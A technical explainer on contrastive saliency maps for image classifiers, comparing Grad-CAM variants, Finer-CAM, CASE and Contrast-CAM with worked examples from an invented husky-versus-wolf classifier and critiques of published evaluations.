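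Max contrast always gives exactly opposite maps for the two highest-scoring classes. Husky and wolf are each other's strongest rivals, so their maps come from the same subtraction in opposite orders, and the second map adds no information. The weighted maps are also nearly opposite here, but only because car has so little weight.

The two methods give different results when there is a third plausible class. Suppose the classifier also has a "malamute" class, with a weight of 1 on fur and 2 on the face mask. Its map is (10, 4, 0, 0) and its logit is 3.5. Wolf is still the runner-up, so the max contrast for husky ignores malamute and remains (8, 0, −4, 0). The weighted contrast becomes about (5.8, 1.5, −2.5, 0). The face counts for less than in the max contrast because malamutes have a similar mask, and the body counts slightly in favour of husky because this network associates fur less strongly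 with malamutes.

Wang and Wang give a real example, a photograph of a bird for which the network gave "groove-billed ani" a probability of 0.484, "fish crow" 0.251 and "shiny cowbird" 0.182. The bird's head supported both the ani and the cowbird, but the cowbird more strongly. The weighted maps showed this, but the max contrast for the ani could not, because it compared the ani only with the crow.

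With two classes there is only one rival, and all three contrasts coincide. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{S_1}$ shows why a single sigmoid output is then enough:

$$P_1 = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}} = \sigma(S_1 - S_2)$$

A single sigmoid output computes this difference directly, which is why its plain map is already contrastive. The same division works for any number of classes:

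$$P_t = \sigma\Big(S_t - \ln\sum_{j \neq t} e^{S_j}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the target's log-odds, the logarithm of $P_t/(1-P_t)$. Its gradient is the gradient of the target's logit minus the sum of the rivals' logit gradients, each weighted by its $\alpha_j$. Weighted contrast is therefore a map of the log-odds.

Merging all the rivals into one map loses some information. Setpal and Liu prove that the complete set of pairwise contrast maps determines the probability exactly. In a network with average pooling and no biases, their formula becomes

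$$P_t = \Big(\sum_j e^{-A_{tj}}\Big)^{-1}$$

where $A_{tj}$ is the average cell of $M_t - M_j$, and the sum includes the target itself. For husky, the averages are 0 against itself, 1 against wolf and 6.5 against car, and the formula returns 0.730. A cell that is zero in every pairwise map has no influence on the probability. A zero in the weighted map is weaker evidence, because a cell may favour the target over one rival and count against it relative to another, and the two effects can cancel.

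### When the network is nearly certain

The factor $P_t(1-P_t)$ peaks at 0.25 when the target's probability is one half, and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.999, the factor is about 0.001, so every cell of the map is very faint. Faintness alone is harmless, because rescaling removes a constant factor and the weights $\alpha_j$ depend only on how the rivals compare with one another.

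Rounding is the main danger. Cai describes an axolotl that an 18-layer ResNet recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it explained the logit but not when it explained the probability. The rounding that Liu and colleagues found in long training runs can also occur here, making the target's coefficient exactly zero while the rivals' coefficients stay nonzero. Rescaling may then brighten a map that consists only of the rivals' evidence with its sign reversed.

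Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as an alternative to the logit and the probability. Its gradient lacks the factor $P_t$ but keeps $1 - P_t$, so it also fades as $P_t$ approaches 1. In Grad-CAM, the probability and log-probability maps are proportional, which explains why Lerma and Lucas saw little difference in their example. Cai's remedy, adding the logit to the log-probability, keeps the map bright but makes it depend again on shifts common to all logits.

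Using the log-odds solves the problem more simply, because their gradient has no vanishing factor. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) offers three scores to explain. One is the log-odds, up to a constant that does not affect the gradient, and the other two correspond to mean and max contrast. In the paper's timings, a log-odds map took 49 milliseconds on average, compared with 52 for ordinary Grad-CAM, so the comparison with every rival adds practically no computing time.

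For problems with many classes, however, Piland and colleagues recommend the mean, because the log-odds version depends heavily on the strongest rival and so varies more. Their argument treats the rivals' logits as random draws and this variation as noise. But a user who asks why the network chose husky for this photograph wants to know which rivals came close, and the variation carries that information. They also count the mean version's ability to reproduce Grad-CAM's maps as an advantage, but it is a drawback if the user hoped to improve on the plain map.

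### Keeping only the positive or negative regions

Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast on five datasets with closely related classes: bird species (CUB-200), aircraft, foods, flowers and car models. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on each and used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they drew a plain map and a weighted one without ReLU. They then kept either the positive or the negative regions of the image and blurred the rest.

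Their score is the relative probability of the two classes. For the second class it is

$$\frac{e^{S_2}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

which ignores every class outside the top two. Keeping the regions that a map marks as evidence for the second class should raise this number, and keeping those marked as evidence against it should lower it. These are the average results for the second class with Grad-CAM:

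| Dataset | Whole image | Positive regions, plain | Positive regions, weighted | Negative regions, plain | Negative regions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food-101 | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flower-102 | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

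The regions that the weighted map marked in favour of the second class were enough to make that class clearly the top prediction. The experiment also covered the top class, a second method equivalent to HiResCAM without ReLU, and two other ways of filling in the removed pixels. On VGG-16, weighted contrast did better in all 120 comparisons.

On the bird dataset, keeping the plain map's positive regions raised the second bird's relative probability to 0.406, but keeping its negative regions raised it slightly more, to 0.418. The sign of a cell was therefore almost no guide to which of the two birds it favoured. Keeping the negative regions also raised the second class's relative probability on the other four datasets. Part of the rise probably comes from the blurring, which weakens the evidence for both classes and pushes their relative probability towards one half. A control with randomly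 chosen regions would show how large that part is.

For one bird photograph, the network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. The plain maps for both classes highlighted the bird. Blurring the negative regions of the plain albatross map, which was meant to raise the albatross's probability, lowered it to 0.013 and raised the fulmar's to 0.953. Blurring the negative regions of the weighted albatross map raised the albatross to 0.835 and lowered the fulmar to 0.002. The choice of map made little difference for the fulmar, whose probability rose to 0.952 with its own plain map and 0.962 with its weighted one. The bird's body supported both species but the fulmar more, so the positive regions of the plain albatross map also contained the evidence for the fulmar.

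In another experiment, Wang and Wang used pixel gradients instead of class activation maps. They nudged every pixel of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images slightly in the direction given by each kind of gradient, and repeated this with nine networks. The weighted gradient raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. Changes in the logit did not match changes in accuracy, since a nudge that raises the husky logit may raise the wolf logit just as much.

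### The 2025 reproduction

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the original paper's main experiments with their own code. On CUB-200 with Grad-CAM and blurring, the second class started at a relative probability of 0.288. Keeping the positive regions raised it to 0.461 with the plain map and 0.759 with the weighted map, close to the original 0.406 and 0.776.

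If the plain and weighted maps had positive regions of different sizes, the larger region would leave more of the image intact, which could bias the comparison. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also made both maps alter the same number of pixels. The gap between the two maps shrank from 0.37 to 0.30, though some of that change could come from training a new network. Region size can explain at most a small part of the original advantage.

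The heatmaps were harder to reproduce. The plain maps for the top two classes again looked alike, and the weighted ones again looked nearly complementary, but the negative areas were much larger than in the original pictures. In the plain Grad-CAM maps, they exceeded the positive areas, contrary to what Wang and Wang had reported. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two groups displayed the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe its display method in enough detail to check. Such a difference affects numbers based on the sign of each cell less than it affects a viewer's impression of the map.

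Eriksson and colleagues also corrected several errors. The printed equation for the pixel experiment had "min" and "max" swapped in the formulas for its limits, which would have let pixel values leave the valid range. They learned from Wang and Wang that the original experiment had allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.003 in total, not the printed 0.001. With these corrections, the weighted and max gradients raised probability and accuracy, while the plain and mean gradients raised the logit. That grouping matches the algebra, in which mean contrast stays close to the plain map. Eriksson and colleagues also say that the albatross and fulmar picture has the wrong input label, so it should not be used as an example of a network error.

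The extension to vision transformers had mixed results. These networks divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, so a feature in a late layer may no longer match its original place in the image. Grad-CAM mostly produced maps with no visible relation to the photograph, whether it explained logits or probabilities. Attention rollout, which traces the exchange of information back to the input patches, worked better. In a picture that was hard for the network to classify as pad thai or rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and explaining the probability sharpened the distinction. The evidence for this is a few selected pictures, without the scores that support the results on birds.

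Eriksson and colleagues' most useful addition was to repeat the bird test on images with one dominant class, which the original experiments had excluded. In these images, the second class had a probability below 0.1, and the top class had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping the top class's positive regions left this average at 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the weighted one. The maps still differed somewhat in their negative regions, which lowered the average to 0.442 and 0.351 respectively.

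When an image is easy to classify, the runner-up is often no more plausible than the third or fourth class. The remaining probability is then spread over many unrelated rivals, whose maps largely cancel when averaged, so weighted contrast moves closer to the plain map. The comparison behind a probability map therefore changes from image to image. It may be husky against wolf for a doubtful photograph and husky against many other classes for an easy one. A user who always wants the comparison with wolf has to specify wolf as the comparison class.

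### Whether the test favours the probability

Eriksson and colleagues object that every score in the original paper depends on the class probabilities, so a map built from the probability was bound to do well. For the pixel experiment, this is nearly a mathematical certainty. When each pixel can change only by a small amount, following the sign of a function's gradient increases that function faster than moving in any other direction, at least for very small steps. The experiment confirms that following the probability gradient raises the probability, but this is little evidence that the gradient makes a better explanation.

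The same objection applies to the blurring test, as the invented classifier shows. Wolf is the second class, with a relative probability of 0.269. Its plain map, (4, 8, 4, 0), has no negative cells, so keeping only the positive cells leaves that probability unchanged. Its weighted map is negative at the face, so the test removes the face. This lowers the husky logit from 5 to 2 but the wolf logit only from 4 to 3, which raises wolf's relative probability to 0.731. The weighted map therefore scores much higher, although the plain map correctly shows every cell that adds to the wolf logit. If the test used the wolf logit itself as the score, the plain map would score higher, by 4 to 3.

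The test is still fair for the question "why albatross and not fulmar?", because the answer depends on the relative probability. But the test cannot show that the plain map explains the logit poorly.

The probability map can also do worse than the logit map on scores based on probability, as it did on two measures in Cai's comparison. Cai used Grad-CAM to produce both maps for the class that an 18-layer ResNet predicted for each image in the full ImageNet validation set. On the masking measure that Oh and Noh also used, the average drop was 30.2 percent with the logit map and 32.6 percent with the probability map, where lower is better. Removing the bright regions instead reduced the predicted class's probability by 42.2 percent with the logit map and 38.9 percent with the probability map, where a larger drop is better.

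Most ImageNet photographs probably have one clearly favoured class, unlike the doubtful ones in the bird test, and rounding may have degraded some of the probability maps. Another, more general reason is that the weights $\alpha_j$ describe the rivals for the intact photograph. Dimming the fur that husky and wolf share can make different classes plausible, and a map weighted towards wolf does not reflect that change.

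A test whose correct answer is known in advance avoids part of the circularity. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to give a fixed wrong label whenever an image contained a trigger pattern. A good map should highlight that trigger. They replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the clean image, checked whether the wrong label disappeared, and measured how much of the trigger the map had highlighted. Grad-CAM and a related method generally did better when used to explain probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path from a blank image did better with logits.

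The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to softmax spreading probability over more categories. It would also narrow if the maps of many rival classes cancelled out. Their result supports using probabilities for CAM methods, but only for evidence that belongs to a single class. No other class shares the trigger, so the test does not show how features that several classes share, such as fur, would appear in either map.

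Wang and Wang conclude that maps of the logit locate objects better, while maps of the probability bring out the contrast between classes, so the choice should depend on what the user needs. Their main experiments include no localisation score, so the claim about locating objects rests largely on how the heatmaps look, but it fits the formula. The plain husky map covers the whole animal, while the weighted contrast map covers only the face.

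## Subtracting one named class from another

A user who wants to know why the network chose husky over wolf can explain the difference between those two logits. Finer-CAM replaces the target's logit in Grad-CAM with

$$S_t - \gamma S_r$$

where $t$ is the target, $r$ is the comparison class, and $\gamma$ is the comparison strength, which sets how much of the rival's score to subtract. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the weight of channel $k$ becomes

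$$\alpha_k^{t,r} = \alpha_k^t - \gamma\,\alpha_k^r$$

The rest of the method stays the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that plain maps do badly on look-alike classes because of the target they explain, not because of how the weights are calculated. Eshghi and colleagues likewise describe Finer-CAM as a change of target.

The main example is a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak. The Grandala, another species in the dataset, is also blue, and the two differ mainly in wing colour. The plain maps for the two classes are nearly identical and bright on the body, because blue feathers raise both logits. Subtracting Grandala moves the bright region to the wings.

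### How much of the rival to subtract

The default strength is 0.6. Rearranging the formula shows what this does:

$$M_t - \gamma M_r = (1-\gamma)\,M_t + \gamma\,(M_t - M_r)$$

The default map is 40 percent plain map and 60 percent full subtraction. For husky against wolf in the invented classifier, the default map is (9.6, 3.2, −2.4, 0), while full subtraction gives (8, 0, −4, 0). The body supports both classes equally, but in the default map it is still a third as bright as the face.

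The leftover plain map can be useful because it keeps the rest of the animal faintly visible around the distinguishing detail. But it can also make a cell bright when that cell doesn't favour the target. At a strength of 0.6, a cell is positive whenever its value for husky is more than 0.6 times its value for wolf. A cell with a value of 7 for husky and 10 for wolf would therefore show up as +1, which looks like evidence for husky even though the cell favours wolf.

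A strength above 1 causes the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues also try a strength of 2 and find that the maps concentrate on even finer details. In the invented classifier, a strength of 2 gives (4, −8, −8, 0), so the body appears to count against husky. Only a strength of 1 gives every cell a sign that matches the class it favours.

Zhang and colleagues chose a comparison strength of 0.6 by masking the brightest pixels and measuring how the probabilities changed. Their main score rose quickly with the comparison strength, peaked at 0.8 and then fell slightly. This test shows whether the brightest pixels matter to the decision, but not whether the fainter ones have the right sign.

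Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of every value in the map. Wolf minus husky is (−8, 0, 4, 0), which highlights the snow, the only part of the photograph that favors wolf over husky. After ReLU, the husky-minus-wolf map shows only the face, so a user who wants to see the evidence for both classes has to draw both maps or leave out ReLU.

### Averaging over several rivals

By default, Finer-CAM compares the target with its three most similar classes and averages the results. The calculation is linear before ReLU, so this is the same as subtracting the average of the three rivals' maps:

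$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{r}\big(M_t - \gamma M_r\big) = M_t - \gamma\,\bar M_r$$

This is a partial version of mean contrast, limited to three classes.

Suppose the invented classifier again has a malamute class, with the map (10, 4, 0, 0). Averaging over wolf and malamute at the default strength gives (7.8, 4.4, −1.2, 0). As with weighted contrast, including malamute dims the face and brightens the body. The map now shows what distinguishes huskies from the two classes on average, but a viewer can no longer tell which regions are evidence against wolf and which are evidence against malamute.

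Zhang and colleagues average the contrast maps across rival classes, then apply ReLU once. Applying ReLU to each map before averaging lowered their main score only slightly, from 0.192 to 0.191. Taking the maximum across rivals instead of the average lowered it to 0.184.

### Why subtracting finished heatmaps gives a different result

Subtracting one ordinary heatmap from another gives the wrong result, because ReLU has already removed the negative values from each, and some of those values belong in the comparison. Husky minus car should be (14, 12, 0, 0). After ReLU the car map is blank, so subtracting it leaves the plain husky map, (12, 8, 0, 0), and loses the evidence that fur counts against "car".

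In an example by Zhang and colleagues, subtracting one finished heatmap from another produced a noisy result, while Finer-CAM left the background clean. They attribute the difference to ReLU, but that may be only part of the explanation. Applying ReLU before the subtraction removes negative values, which can dim a cell of the final map but never brighten it. ReLU could therefore make the background look brighter only indirectly, by dimming the peak before the software rescales the map.

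Rescaling each heatmap before subtracting causes errors more directly. The finished husky and wolf heatmaps are (1, 0.67, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Their difference is (0.5, −0.33, −0.5, 0), which makes the body seem to be evidence for wolf. Subtracting the weights or the raw maps, and applying ReLU and rescaling only at the end, avoids both problems.

### How well Finer-CAM does in tests

Zhang and colleagues designed a score called the relative confidence drop. They mask the brightest pixels of a map and record the probabilities of the target and its most similar class before and after. Writing $P'$ for a probability after masking, the score is

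$$\mathrm{RD} = (P_t - P'_t) - (P_r - P'_r)$$

A high value means the masked pixels mattered more to the target than to the rival. In the invented classifier, masking the face lowers the husky probability from 0.730 to 0.265 and raises the wolf probability from 0.269 to 0.721, for a score of 0.92. Masking the body gives a score of 0.01. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the rival gains most of what the target loses, so the score is close to twice the ordinary drop in the target's probability.

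The table compares Grad-CAM with its Finer-CAM version, using linear classifiers trained on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The relative drop is measured with 5 percent of the pixels masked.

| Dataset | Relative drop, plain | Relative drop, Finer | Localisation, plain | Localisation, Finer | Deletion, plain | Deletion, Finer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
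| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – | 0.037 | 0.039 |

The relative drop improved in 29 of 30 comparisons across five datasets, three CAM methods and two sets of image features. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525 with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, where the relative drop fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

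The gains are modest, however. On Birds-525, switching from Grad-CAM to plain LayerCAM raises the score from 0.174 to 0.186, two-thirds as much as adding the comparison does.

The score also favours the method by design, because the method subtracts the rival class's logit and the score subtracts the rival class's drop. Comparing the target only with the second most likely class scored 0.198, better than the default average over three rivals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison optimises the score directly. Weighted contrast had the same advantage in the earlier blurring tests.

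The localisation score is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside a box around the object. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to cleaner backgrounds. If two birds appear on beaches, the sand supports both classes and fades when one is subtracted from the other. Training against a rival with the same background has the same effect, but subtraction doesn't require retraining. The score doesn't measure whether the map highlights the right part of the bird, since a map of the grosbeak's feet would score as well as a map of its wings.

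The deletion score is the area under the curve of the target's probability as pixels are removed, starting with the brightest in the activation map. A lower score is better. Finer-CAM barely changed this score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the full curve is a poor test of small details and ignores the rival class. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for Finer-CAM comes largely from the score they designed themselves. Even the small gain on Birds-525 is doubtful, because the supplement gives a deletion score of 0.080, not 0.076, for what appears to be the same setup.

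They also checked whether the highlighted parts match real differences between species. CUB-200 includes labels for attributes such as crests and head colour. For a target class and the class most similar to it, they took the three attributes that differed most and used CLIP to draw a map of each. In one example the classifier's map matched the map of the crest, and in another it matched the map of the blue around the head. This is closer to the ideal test, but it consists of two examples, and the reference maps are themselves heatmaps from a neural network.

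When Finer-CAM failed, the classifier had often predicted the wrong class, and both the plain and the contrast maps covered large areas outside the object. Zhang and colleagues treat these as failures of explanation, but a network may misclassify an image because it relied on the background, and a map that highlights the background would then be accurate.

### The projection in CASE

CASE, the method that passed Williamson and colleagues' overlap test on every network, calculates how much to subtract. It first uses a validation set to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It averages their gradients and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as this average. For a network with average pooling and a linear layer, we can write the step with the class weights. If $\mathbf{w}_t$ lists the target's channel weights and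 $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ the average weights of the rivals, the new weights are

$$\mathbf{w}_\perp = \mathbf{w}_t - \frac{\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \bar{\mathbf{w}}}{\|\bar{\mathbf{w}}\|^2}\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}$$

Suppose wolf is the only rival. The husky weights for fur, face mask and snow are (2, 2, 0), and the wolf weights are (2, 0, 1). The dot product of the husky and wolf weights is 4, and the dot product of the wolf weights with themselves is 5. CASE therefore subtracts 4/5 of the wolf weights from the husky weights, leaving (0.4, 2, −0.8), and the map before ReLU is (8.8, 1.6, −3.2, 0). Finer-CAM with a strength of 0.8 would give the same map.

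The new weights are at right angles to the wolf weights, so changing the channel values slightly in the direction of the new weights would raise the husky logit and leave the wolf logit unchanged. The projection removes everything along the rival's direction, including evidence against the rival. The result can therefore differ from a map of the features that favour one class over the other, and the difference can be large for unlike classes. For example, fur has a weight of 2 for husky and −1 for car, so it is the best reason for choosing husky over car. But car's weights involve only fur, so CASE removes fur altogether and returns (8, 0, 0, 0), where full subtraction gives (14, 12, 0, 0).

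CASE normally avoids this situation because it chooses classes that the network confuses with the target. But it chooses them once for each target class, using the whole validation set. For a photograph of a husky in an unusual setting, the second-highest-scoring class might not be among the three chosen for huskies, and the map would then leave out the most relevant comparison class.

The target's weights could also point in almost exactly the same direction as the rivals' average, leaving almost nothing to draw. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this and found none in which the remaining gradient was less than one ten-thousandth of the original. This rules out a complete collapse, but the threshold is very low. A map with only 1 percent of the gradient remaining would pass, and rescaling would still stretch it to full brightness.

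In the masking test mentioned earlier, which hides the brightest 5 percent of pixels, the predicted class's probability fell by these average amounts:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
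| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

CASE performed similarly to the other methods in most comparisons, with statistically significant differences in only five of 20. It did better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt, and worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG.

The fifth is the comparison with Grad-CAM++ on VGG, where the paper's text and table conflict. The text reports a significantly larger drop for Grad-CAM++ than for CASE, but the table gives 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.132 for CASE. If the table is right, CASE did better than the text reports.

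Williamson and colleagues attribute the contrast maps' poorer results on VGG to a mismatch between distinctive features and influential ones. Hiding a dog's whole head removes evidence for every breed and may let unrelated classes gain probability. Hiding only the markings that identify the breed may disrupt the classification less. On this account, a contrast map can do worse on a masking test and still correctly show what distinguishes two breeds.

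### What a common shift does to each method

Finer-CAM and CASE both subtract only part of the rival class's map in this example, so adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature can change either method's map. The table shows husky against wolf in the original classifier and in the two altered versions from earlier, one with 3 added to every snow weight and one with centred weights.

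| Method | Original weights | 3 added to snow weights | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full subtraction | (8, 0, −4, 0) | (8, 0, −4, 0) | (8, 0, −4, 0) |
| Finer-CAM, strength 0.6 | (9.6, 3.2, −2.4, 0) | (9.6, 3.2, 2.4, 0) | (7.7, 1.6, −2.9, 0) |
| CASE projection | (8.8, 1.6, −3.2, 0) | (8.8, 1.6, −0.8, 0) | (7.3, 4.2, −1.2, 0) |

With Finer-CAM, the added snow weight makes the snow, which is evidence for wolf, look like evidence for husky. The remaining 40 percent of the plain map adds 0.4 × 3 × 4 = 4.8 to the snow cell, which is enough to change its sign.

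With CASE, the snow fades but stays negative. If we add $d$ to every snow weight, the projected snow weight is

$$-\frac{4}{4 + (1+d)^2}$$

which never becomes positive but gets closer to zero as $d$ grows. A large enough shift would make the snow practically invisible, although its effect on the choice between husky and wolf would be the same as before.

Centring the weights first makes either method independent of the shift but also changes how much CASE subtracts. The centred husky and wolf weights are almost at right angles, so instead of subtracting 80 percent of the wolf map, CASE adds about 6 percent of it. The body is then more than half as bright as the face. Having only three classes exaggerates this effect, because centring pushes a few classes apart much more than it would a thousand. Still, the example shows that the amount CASE subtracts depends partly on the shift, which the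 predictions do not determine.

Setpal and Liu avoid the problem by always subtracting the rival class's entire map. A Finer-CAM user can do the same by setting the strength to 1, but this loses the faint outline of the object.

### Differences or shared features?

Finer-CAM and CASE both treat a contrast as the evidence that remains after removing what the classes share. Contrast-CAM addresses the same question, but its developers have described its results in two incompatible ways. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) explain why a network predicted one class and not another by replacing the logit gradient in Grad-CAM with the gradient of a loss. This is the loss that the network would incur if the other class were the correct label.

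With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class is its probability, minus 1 for the class used as the label. Before any ReLU, and apart from a constant factor, the map is therefore

$$\sum_j P_j M_j - M_r$$

For the husky photograph with wolf as the label, this gives about (5.8, −0.01, −2.9, 0). The face is bright, the snow is negative and the shared body almost disappears. This is the map of the wolf probability with its sign reversed, up to a constant factor, so it shows what counts against wolf. The coefficients sum to zero, so a shift common to all classes has no effect.

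The 2020 paper describes the maps as differences. When the question is why a bird is a spoonbill and not a flamingo, the method highlights the neck, because a flamingo's is longer and S-shaped. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) instead defines the contrastive features as the intersection of the two classes' features, which would mean the shared ones. It repeats this definition for a seismic image in which the network had to distinguish a fault from a salt dome, but still uses the spoonbill's neck as an example of a difference.

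The formula supports the 2020 description. A simple map of shared evidence could instead take the smaller of the husky and wolf values in each cell. This gives (4, 8, 0, 0), which is brightest on the body, the region that Contrast-CAM almost removes.

Contrast-CAM can also reflect classes other than the two being compared, because every class with some probability enters the sum. With car as the label, the husky photograph gives about (11.8, 12.0, 1.1, 0). The snow gets 1.1, even though it affects neither the husky logit nor the car logit, because wolf has 27 percent of the probability and snow supports wolf. Fully subtracting the car map gives zero for the snow.

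The formula also explains why, when the label is the predicted class itself, the map shows what keeps the network from being completely certain. Prabhushankar and colleagues found that for a photograph of a bull-mastiff and a cat, this map highlighted the cat. In the invented classifier, the same calculation for husky gives about (−2.2, −0.01, 1.1, 0), which highlights the snow.

Grad-CAM's counterfactual map shows evidence against the target class without requiring a named rival. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the target's gradient and then apply ReLU, so the map shows regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the target. If the target is "cat" and the picture contains a cat and a dog, the map should highlight the dog.

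For the husky photograph, the counterfactual map is blank because the plain husky map has no negative cells. Yet removing the snow would raise the husky probability from 0.730 to 0.880. The snow is absent from the counterfactual map because it affects the husky probability only through the wolf logit. Full subtraction gives the snow a value of −4.

Contrastive relevance propagation, the modified form of LRP that separated the zebra from the elephant, has two versions. In both, Gu and colleagues first propagate the target's score back to the pixels. In one version, they then divide the same score evenly among all the other classes, propagate it back from them, and subtract the result. In the other, they reverse the signs of the target's own final weights instead, so this version, like the counterfactual map, uses no other class. Both versions set negative results to zero.

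If the rivals get the same total score as the target, the two LRP maps have equal sums, because LRP preserves the total as it moves backward. Their difference therefore sums to zero before negative values are removed. We can imitate this with class activation maps by using wolf as the only rival and scaling its map's average up from 4 to 5. The difference is then (7, −2, −5, 0). The body now seems to favour wolf, and the map no longer averages to 1, the gap between the logits.

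Gu and colleagues tested their method by covering a small patch of the image at each map's brightest point and measuring how far the target's activation fell. On VGG-16, the fall was 0.371 with standard LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation produced a larger fall, 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. The test therefore shows that the contrastive maps found influential pixels, but it is little help in judging whether those pixels distinguish one class from another.

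In a map of differences, a zero for husky minus wolf can mean that a region supports neither class, like the sky in the invented example, or that it supports both strongly, like the body. This ambiguity is a disadvantage, and it may explain the appeal of showing shared features.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, deal with this by reporting the two parts of the subtraction separately. Their method works with visual concepts extracted from a network's features instead of image regions, but we can apply the same idea to the channels of the invented classifier:

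| Channel | Effect on husky logit | Effect of subtracting wolf logit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Face mask | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Snow | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The totals add up to the logit gap of 1. Fur is evidence for both classes, so it cancels, while the face mask and the snow each affect only one. A feature can also raise one logit and lower the other, as fur does for husky and car.

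Visser and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Several concepts that were important for "beagle" also strongly raised the score for "English foxhound", which the network often confuses with "beagle". One concept extracted from beagle images favoured the foxhound overall. More of the same concepts clearly supported "beagle" when the comparison class was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

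They then tested 202 pairs of classes by removing the two concepts that their method ranked highest. This moved the gap between the logits in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. Their method also did better than ranking concepts by their importance to the target alone, most clearly for concepts that favoured the rival. A ranking based only on the target cannot identify those concepts, just as a plain husky map doesn't show that the snow matters.

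## Look-alikes, unlike classes and groups as the comparison

In the invented classifier, husky minus car gives (14, 12, 0, 0), which covers the whole animal. Husky minus wolf gives (8, 0, −4, 0), which leaves only the face and counts the snow against husky. The photograph, the network and the target class are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the rival. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) argues that a coarse map of the whole object may be enough to explain a choice between cats and dogs, but that for two species of bird such a map hides the parts that mattered.

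### How close two classes are in their weights

A contrast map applies the difference between two lists of class weights to the feature maps. The length of that difference depends on the lengths of the two lists and the angle θ between them:

$$\|\mathbf{w}_c - \mathbf{w}_d\|^2 = \|\mathbf{w}_c\|^2 + \|\mathbf{w}_d\|^2 - 2\,\|\mathbf{w}_c\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_d\|\cos\theta$$

The cosine of θ is the cosine similarity of the two classes. It is 1 if their weights point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table compares husky with three rivals, including the malamute class from earlier, which has a weight of 1 on fur and 2 on the face mask.

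| Rival | Husky weights minus rival weights | Length | Cosine similarity | Contrast map | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.95 | (2, 4, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Wolf | (0, 2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.63 | (8, 0, −4, 0) | 1 |
| Car | (3, 2, 0) | 3.61 | −0.71 | (14, 12, 0, 0) | 6.5 |

No cell of the contrast map can exceed the length of the weight difference times the length of the list of channel values at that cell. For the body, where only fur responds, this limit is 8.9 against wolf and 14.4 against car, and the actual values are 0 and 12. Close weights therefore guarantee a faint map, but even with distant weights the map can still be faint in a region that lacks the features on which the two classes differ.

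Cosine similarity is a less reliable guide than the length of the difference between two classes' weights, because adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature changes the cosine. For example, adding 3 to every class's snow weight raises the cosine from 0.63 to 0.87 for husky and wolf, and from −0.71 to 0.54 for husky and car. The shift doesn't change the predictions, the contrast maps or the length of any difference.

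Zhang and colleagues, who developed Finer-CAM, compared class weights on three datasets. The average cosine similarity was low, but each class had a few others with very similar weights. They also note that Finer-CAM may do no better than a plain map when the target is very different from every other class. In the invented classifier, comparing husky with car likewise gives a map similar to the plain one. After rescaling, husky minus car is (1, 0.86, 0, 0) and the plain husky map is (1, 0.67, 0, 0).

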